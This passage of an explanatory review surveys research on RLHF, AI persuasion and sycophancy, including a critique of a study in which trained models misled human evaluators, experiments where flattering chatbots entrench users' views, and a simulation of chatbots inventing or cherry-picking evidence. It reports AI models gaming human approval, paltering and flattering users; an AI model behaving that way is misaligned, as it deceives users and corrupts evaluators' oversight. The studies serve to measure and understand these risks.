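Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first tried to build on this experiment. They reran the training for the reading task with the general reward and, as in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released with the original code also favored one letter, choosing B for 88.5% of questions.

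They traced this to the passages, which the training code cut to fewer than 500 tokens, under a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the reading model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise it, training could improve only how the argument sounded.

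Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave it and the reward model the whole passage, and had Llama reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the missing text.

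The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style that confused the evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect, so the programming result is now more reliable than the reading results.

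Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, since real raters often lack the time to consult a long source. But the team did not mention the restrictions in their paper, and presented the set-up as standard practice. A developer who noticed that a model could not see the text it was asked about would fix that before training.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not show their corrected model's answers to people, so they have not established that the model's remaining mistakes are any easier to spot. They also do not dispute the original human judgements. The evaluators had the passage and could have checked the trained model's answers against it, but wrong answers still persuaded them.

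The two results are compatible if training on approval improves whatever the model is able to improve. When the model can find the correct answer and the reward model can recognise it, training rewards accuracy. When neither is true, the model can raise its ratings only by arguing more persuasively. Real assistants sometimes face this second situation, as with the hard misconceptions in the previous section, where neither crowd workers nor the reward model could reliably pick out the false answer. But the 24-point rise in accepted errors comes from a case where this was true almost all the time, so it shouldn't be treated as an estimate for ordinary chatbots.

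The evaluators' circumstances also matter. Three minutes is a short time to search a long passage for one fact, although many users spend less time on a chatbot's answer. But users can ask follow-up questions, look things up elsewhere or come back the next day. Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment with a large current model, longer time limits and evaluators of varying skill.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later comparison of a model before and after RLHF, finds a similar pattern using a different measure. It counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common on a test called Marketplace. These counts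 do not show whether anyone came to believe something false.

### Training a model to change minds

Other research trains models to persuade people rather than please them, using a reward model that predicts how far a person's opinion will move instead of how much they will like the answer. These aims can conflict, because telling people they are right usually pleases them without changing their opinion, while an effective argument against their view may annoy them. Studies of persuasion therefore show how optimisation can affect beliefs, but they can't establish that training on ratings has had this effect.

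The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, and those in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A typical discussion lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no such conversation.

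To train for persuasion, the researchers fit a reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. The reward model predicted the change in belief from the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted change. This is the best-of-N selection described in the previous section, with belief change in place of a rating.

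| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted belief change (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on the most persuasive past conversations (open models) | no clear effect | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
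| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 points | higher, where later training was the same |

Using a reward model to select replies raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version). The same method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models that had already been through their developers' own training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to select from.

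The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most interesting evidence on ordinary preference training. The researchers say the versions are equal in scale and differ only in the later stages of training. The newer one was more persuasive and much less accurate, although OpenAI had not, as far as outsiders know, tried to make it better at political persuasion. Human ratings are part of those later stages and may have contributed, but so may anything else OpenAI changed. Both versions were also instructed to persuade, and they may differ less when a user simply asks a question.

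The models' persuasiveness mostly tracked the number of checkable claims they made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of packing a conversation with facts, because a model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes will get more of them wrong. Still, about four-fifths of all the claims were accurate.

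Training on ratings may make assistants more persuasive by making their answers longer. Raters tend to reward longer answers, which have room for more claims, and people change their minds more when they read more claims. Researchers have measured each step separately, in different models and with different people, but nobody has measured all of them in one model.

### A direct comparison of training stages

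Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how persuasive an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was after each stage of its training. The 835 American participants each read texts on ten divisive issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and gave an opinion before and after each one.

The researchers trained the model in three stages. They began with text from conspiracy websites, because without this step, even a version of the model altered to refuse less would not follow their instruction to be more persuasive. They then used examples of persuasive arguments. The last stage was preference optimisation, a form of preference training. The researchers used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to favour the one that had persuaded earlier readers more.

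Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This does not show that preference training fails to make models more convincing, because the study's pairs recorded which argument persuaded people, not which one they liked. The pairs also came from the same collection as the previous stage's examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and that failing to detect a difference does not establish that there is none.

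The result is also the reverse of the earlier one, in which a reward model had a clear effect and imitating persuasive conversations did not. One explanation is that the earlier models could already argue sensibly, whereas a model newly trained on conspiracy websites still had to learn how. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4, when told to persuade and given a profile of each reader, persuaded people no more than a neutral text did, which is hard to reconcile with much larger experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study, meaning they did not publish their planned analysis before collecting the data.

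### When nobody asks for persuasion

People mostly use assistants for information and advice, so it matters whether models persuade without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, into opening questions. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and a language model that played the user. Another model labeled the persuasive techniques in each reply. When the models weren't told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same posts.

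The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts ordinary reason-giving as a technique. The most common technique was logical appeal, found in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones. Giving a reason for a piece of advice is a logical appeal, and an adviser who never gave reasons would be a worse one. The audit used simulated users, so it could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's beliefs. It does show how assistants argue by default, which is mostly through reasons, evidence and the framing of an issue. They used encouragement in about half of their replies on mental health.

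Poungpeth and colleagues also ran conversations in which they instructed the models to persuade. The models then invited the user to reflect in 3.7% of replies, compared with about 21% without the instruction. This suggests that persuasion experiments make assistants look more one-sided than they are in everyday use.

An experiment with real users shows that chatbots can nonetheless shift opinions without being told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some spoke to a model with no assigned position and others to a model told to maintain one. A control group only recorded their own views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough moved people almost one point towards that view, compared with the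 control group. The model told to hold the opposite position produced a shift of 0.4 points, and the model with no assigned position still moved people 0.4 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers coded each conversation for sycophancy, defined as softening any disagreement until it no longer challenged the user. They found it in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and 87% of the others. Sycophancy had no detectable association with how much opinions changed. But people in sycophantic conversations tended to feel that the assistant shared their views, enjoy the conversation, and think it persuasive, so they seem to have mistaken enjoyment for persuasion.

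This is weak evidence that pleasing users and persuading them are separate effects. Only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, so there were few to compare with the rest, and the researchers did not vary sycophancy experimentally. They also studied only one topic and one model, which has since been retired. But if the finding holds up, a company that trains its assistant on user satisfaction will make it feel more convincing without necessarily changing more users' minds.

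### Chatbots against champion debaters

The third step of the argument depends on a comparison between AI and people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a leading AI model or a human, who tried to change their view on a British policy question. Participants did not know which they were talking to, so special trust in machines can't explain the results.

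AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and researched them in advance. The best human performers won up to £1,000. No individual human in the first two studies outdid the average AI result, even after the debaters had spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them.

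The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

A lead that depends on speed and length fits the offloading explanation at least as well as the ratings explanation. Any fluent, well-informed model that answers at once could fill a conversation with claims, whatever its training had rewarded. Every AI in the study was a finished commercial product, so the study could not compare them with versions that lacked preference training. The models also had instructions to rely on information, and may behave differently in ordinary use.

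Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their views again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, by contrast, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation thus has a small but real lasting effect, and nobody knows whether these effects add up for someone who consults a chatbot every day.

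In a final study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Is being persuaded a failure of critical thinking?

Changing one's mind in response to good evidence is part of thinking critically. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and nobody counts that as damage. A 13-point shift on a policy question could come from careful attention to a dozen facts that were new to the participant. Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether the participant thought critically.

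A better sign of weak evaluation is that bad arguments move people as much as good ones. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were also linked just as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up.

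It would be harsh to blame the participants, because few people could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and it is sensible to believe most of what a well-informed stranger says when most of it is true. The AI's pace may also have left them less time to think of objections. If so, psychological theory predicts that their new opinions would fade faster than those formed in slower conversations with humans, because views adopted without much thought tend not to last. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', though both figures are imprecise.

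The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because its questions had correct answers. With the task-specific reward, overall approval rose by only 6 points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24. About half the answers were wrong, so evaluators had probably also become less willing to accept correct ones. Their judgments were then wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The arguments had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is more serious than making people more trusting in general, even if the faulty training exaggerated the effect.

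But the material caused this failure, and none of these experiments tested how people reason after they stop using the assistant. They do suggest that users of a persuasive assistant need better judgement, or more time to check, to make as few mistakes as before.

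## Do people prefer assistants that serve them worse?

If agreeable assistants are superstimuli, people should like them more but benefit less from them as they become more agreeable. Several experiments since 2025 have tested this by measuring both outcomes in people who used more and less agreeable assistants. The researchers mostly varied agreeableness by instructing the model or adjusting it directly, not by training it on ratings, so their results concern the effects of agreeable behaviour on people, whatever its source.

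### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, lawbreaking and other harmful conduct.

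The usual summary is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the Reddit community had sided with none of the Reddit posters in the study, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the measure also ignores replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to advice requests. When the models did take a side, they usually took the user's.

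Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit dilemmas. They read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the crowd's verdict, and then wrote a message to the other party. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows how much sycophancy changed two ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

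| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying its supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other party, 75% of people who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6–9% more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

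These differences are hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral reply. One assistant told people they were right and the other told them they were wrong, so criticism may have produced part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that included a neutral assistant. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The experiment measured different outcomes from Cheng's, but the result suggests that Cheng's differences would be smaller against a neutral comparison.

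It is also uncertain how badly the sycophantic replies served people. In the imagined dilemmas, a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence was probably a mistake, but participants were only role-playing. The live chats concerned real relationships, but nobody knew who had been right, and some participants who declined to apologise may have had no reason to.

Endorsements had about the same effect on participants' judgements whether their tone was warm and human-like or machine-like. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and this omission may explain more of their effect than tone does.

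### Preferred to what?

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal problem briefly with each of three unlabelled assistants: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

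The preference looks different when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in its default form with three versions instructed to be accuracy-first, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of answers correct, the default with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. Without that pressure, all four were about equally accurate on a general knowledge test.

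Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the four assistants. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first assistant 0.78 points less respectful than the default, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test that participants never saw, so the participants had not knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a tactful assistant that put accuracy first might have done better.

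In a much larger experiment, people liked extra sycophancy slightly less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans discussed decisions with a chatbot that was either typical of current products or instructed to make them feel confident in whatever they were leaning towards. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task. These differences are tiny, but they give a company no reason to make its assistant flatter users more.

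People therefore seem to dislike an assistant that stops agreeing with them but don't reward one that agrees more than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, companies are under pressure to maintain that level, not to raise it.

### Whether decisions suffer

Conlon and Schwardmann also compared both chatbots with no chatbot. Each participant faced ten of 30 tasks from earlier economics research, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

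The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. Their choices should have moved further apart if people had simply absorbed what the chatbot said. People also made smaller errors on the tasks with correct answers. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chats to push people apart.

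The more sycophantic chatbot was still worse than the ordinary one. With it, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the moderating effect disappeared. It also seemed to reduce errors less, while making people more certain of their choices. But it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did.

The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things its user had not thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did. They acknowledge that people may react differently to questions that involve their identity or pride, which estimating a tax bill seldom does.

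In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people discussed divisive political issues with chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the topics included gun rights and abortion, and participants first stated their views and how certain they were. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

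Rathje and colleagues traced these effects to different features of the conversation. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove the validation and still have an assistant that entrenches its users' opinions, or keep the validation and supply facts from both sides. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models, which were not instructed to be sycophantic, did not shift attitudes in these experiments.

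An ordinary chatbot did mislead people in an experiment closer to critical thinking. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which the solver tries to discover a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two will find that 10, 12, 14 fits, but it would also fit if the numbers only had to increase. The solver can discover the error only by testing an example that breaks the suspected rule. Both the default and the explicitly sycophantic assistant made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses.

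These results can both be true because the tasks require different kinds of help. Advice about a tax bill can help even if the adviser is agreeable, because it contains information the person lacks. In the number puzzle, the person needs evidence against their guess, which an agreeable assistant is least likely to offer.

Some tasks may be too easy for sycophancy to matter. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four assistants and revise. People added more words with the accuracy-first assistant than with the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were about equally good in every group.

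### Liking and wanting over a month

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for a milder version of this split among users of friendly chatbots.

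Kirk and colleagues adjusted an openly available Llama model with a steering vector, a pattern that strengthens a behaviour when added to the model's internal activity and weakens it when subtracted. The behaviour was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They used five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with the unaltered model at zero. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at +0.28.

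A representative sample of 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, this gap had fallen to 4 points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. Overall, people's ratings of helpfulness did not differ between the two. People liked the model most at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of +0.5, and less at +1.

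People grew more attached to the chatbots while liking them less. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. Users of those versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by almost 6 points compared with users of the cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect.

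It is less clear whether this amounts to wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, and people can be sorry to say goodbye without craving another conversation. At the end, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. But those who had used warm versions were no more likely to do so, on average, than those who had used cold ones.

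Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Fluctuations in the ratings alone would put some people in this group, so the difference between versions is more informative than the 23% figure. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed this pattern. Combining a relationship-seeking model with personal conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people.

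Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after the month. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, give or take about 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small effects over that period. People felt a little better right after talking to the warm versions, but this benefit also shrank. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, the politics group had better emotional health and the personal group had about the same, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

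This is the best evidence that an assistant can become more appealing without becoming more beneficial. It does not show that benefit falls as appeal rises, because the warm and cold versions left people equally healthy and seemed equally helpful. The results also suggest that more warmth is not always more attractive and that the attraction can fade.

These results do show a problem with ratings. The warm versions had their largest advantage on the first day of Kirk's study, and a rater who judges an answer or a short conversation is in the same position as participants were that day. Ratings collected after a month would reduce that advantage but not remove it. A company that measured success by how many users returned might also mistake attachment for satisfaction.

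When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, some of them saying that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers, and users protested again when it retired the model in February 2026. These protests are only anecdotal evidence of what users want, since the protesters were self-selected and people also complain when a company removes a familiar tool. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not know which model they were using, were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it was GPT-5.2 than if it was GPT-4o. But they spent only three minutes with it on an economic decision, which is too short a time to become attached.

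### Competing with friends

Chatbots might also do harm by making other people seem less satisfying to talk to. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and then predicted how a conversation with the person they had named would go. Compared with the neutral group, those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

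The paper's title suggests that the sense of effort grows over time, but the researchers measured it after a single conversation and did not measure it in their three-week study. In that study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent as much time with other people.

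The effect is small, even though Ibrahim and colleagues tried to bring it out by choosing topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group showed no loss of intellectual humility, and rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did. Rathje and colleagues did find that boost to self-regard after brief conversations, so it may be short-lived or depend on the topic.

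People in the sycophantic group felt more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on. In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood over the month, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. The results could differ because the studies tested different behaviours, agreeing with someone and acting like their friend, or because they used different models and topics. It is too early to say whether people generally feel more or less understood by a chatbot over time.

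### How a perfect reasoner could end up deluded

The experiments last a month at most and study ordinary users, but the most alarming reports concern extreme cases. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

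The imagined user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out thinking each equally likely. In the simulations, the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
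3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. If the user hears twelve more reports of danger than of safety, the odds on danger become 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. The user is then more than 99% sure of something false, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

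The user's opinion influences the chatbot's report, which in turn influences the user's next opinion. The chance that the next report supports the truth is

π × (user's belief in the truth) + (1 − π) × 3/5

| User's belief in the truth | Impartial chatbot (π = 0) | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 10% | 60% | 35% | 20% |

An impartial chatbot keeps pulling a mistaken user back towards the truth. With a chatbot that aims only to please, at π = 0.8, a user whose belief in the truth has fallen to 10% will hear support for it only one time in five, and will probably become more mistaken. The same chatbot pushes a user who starts out leaning towards the truth to justified confidence.

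Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of π they tested. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, they happened half the time. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so agreeing with the user did damage beyond that of false information.

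Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. Each round has two pieces of evidence, and at least one points the wrong way 64% of the time, so a flattering chatbot can often find true evidence to support a false opinion.

The researchers also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and work out how sycophantic it is from its replies. These users spiraled much less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery became obvious and the users discounted it. The users found selectively chosen facts harder to detect than made-up ones, so a chatbot that never lied misled them more often than one that did.

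The remaining risk to these informed users is small. If a user correctly understands how the chatbot works, the rules of probability limit their chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The high rates in the first simulations come from users who wrongly assume the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

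The model also leaves out most of the ways people correct mistaken beliefs. Its user never asks a doctor, reads a newspaper or notices that vaccinated friends are well. The user discusses one yes-or-no question for 100 rounds and treats each report as new, independent evidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's short chats about everyday decisions, by contrast, a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. The model is most relevant to people who spend weeks discussing one idea with a chatbot and nobody else.

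Some of the simulated users end up deluded even though their reasoning never gets worse, which is another reason not to treat a false belief as a sign of weakened critical thinking.

### Does calling it a superstimulus add anything?

A superstimulus outdoes something natural, and the most plausible candidate here is the experience of being understood by someone close. In Ibrahim and colleagues' surveys, people wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths more from friends and family than from AI, and a sycophantic assistant provided more of both than a neutral one. But after three weeks, people in the sycophantic group still felt slightly more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. They also remained slightly more inclined to ask friends and family for advice.

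Cheng and colleagues compared human and AI sources more directly by giving people identical replies and telling some that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the source more, rated the replies higher and were more willing to return. Chatbots may endorse people's actions far more often than humans do, but this frequent endorsement has not yet produced a stronger response than endorsement from a person.

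Human flatterers seem to have the same effects. In that experiment, a sycophantic reply changed people's judgement of themselves about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Chandra and colleagues point out that powerful people have always attracted yes-men, and that adolescent friends can make each other more anxious by repeatedly validating each other's worries. Their model could also describe a human flatterer. The main difference is that few people can pay someone to flatter them, but almost anyone can use a chatbot at any hour. Chatbots could therefore do harm on a large scale even if no single conversation had more effect than a friend's flattery.

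To be useful, the label should also predict something that the ordinary observation "people like flattery" does not. The experiments on both sycophancy and warmth show that a more extreme feature is not always more attractive. This doesn't refute the comparison, because gull chicks also responded less to a rod once it became too thick. But the label doesn't predict where the appeal will peak, so researchers have to find that by experiment.

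Calling flattery a supernormal stimulus implies that it makes people function worse, not just that they like it. The evidence for this is mixed. The number puzzle results support it, but Kirk's trial found neither benefit nor harm from added warmth, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot improved decisions. The distinction between liking and wanting comes from addiction research, not from Tinbergen, whose gull chicks lost interest in the model they saw most often.

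The superstimulus account's more distinctive prediction is that people will choose the imitation even when the real thing is available, as Tinbergen's birds preferred plaster eggs to their own. None of these experiments offered that choice. Researchers could test the prediction by letting people with a personal problem choose, over several weeks, between a prompt reply from a friend and one from a sycophantic assistant. The account would gain support if people increasingly chose the assistant even though the friend's advice served them better.

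## How often do people accept wrong answers from an AI?

A pleasant and persuasive assistant does little harm if people notice when it is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people who consulted a chatbot about reasoning puzzles accepted four out of five of its wrong answers. That figure overstates how much they over-relied on the chatbot, because many of them would have made the same mistake without it. Accepting nearly everything an assistant says is also sometimes sensible, even though some of it will be wrong.

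### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 attempts at puzzles. They adapted the puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

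Participants with access to the AI saw a GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone.

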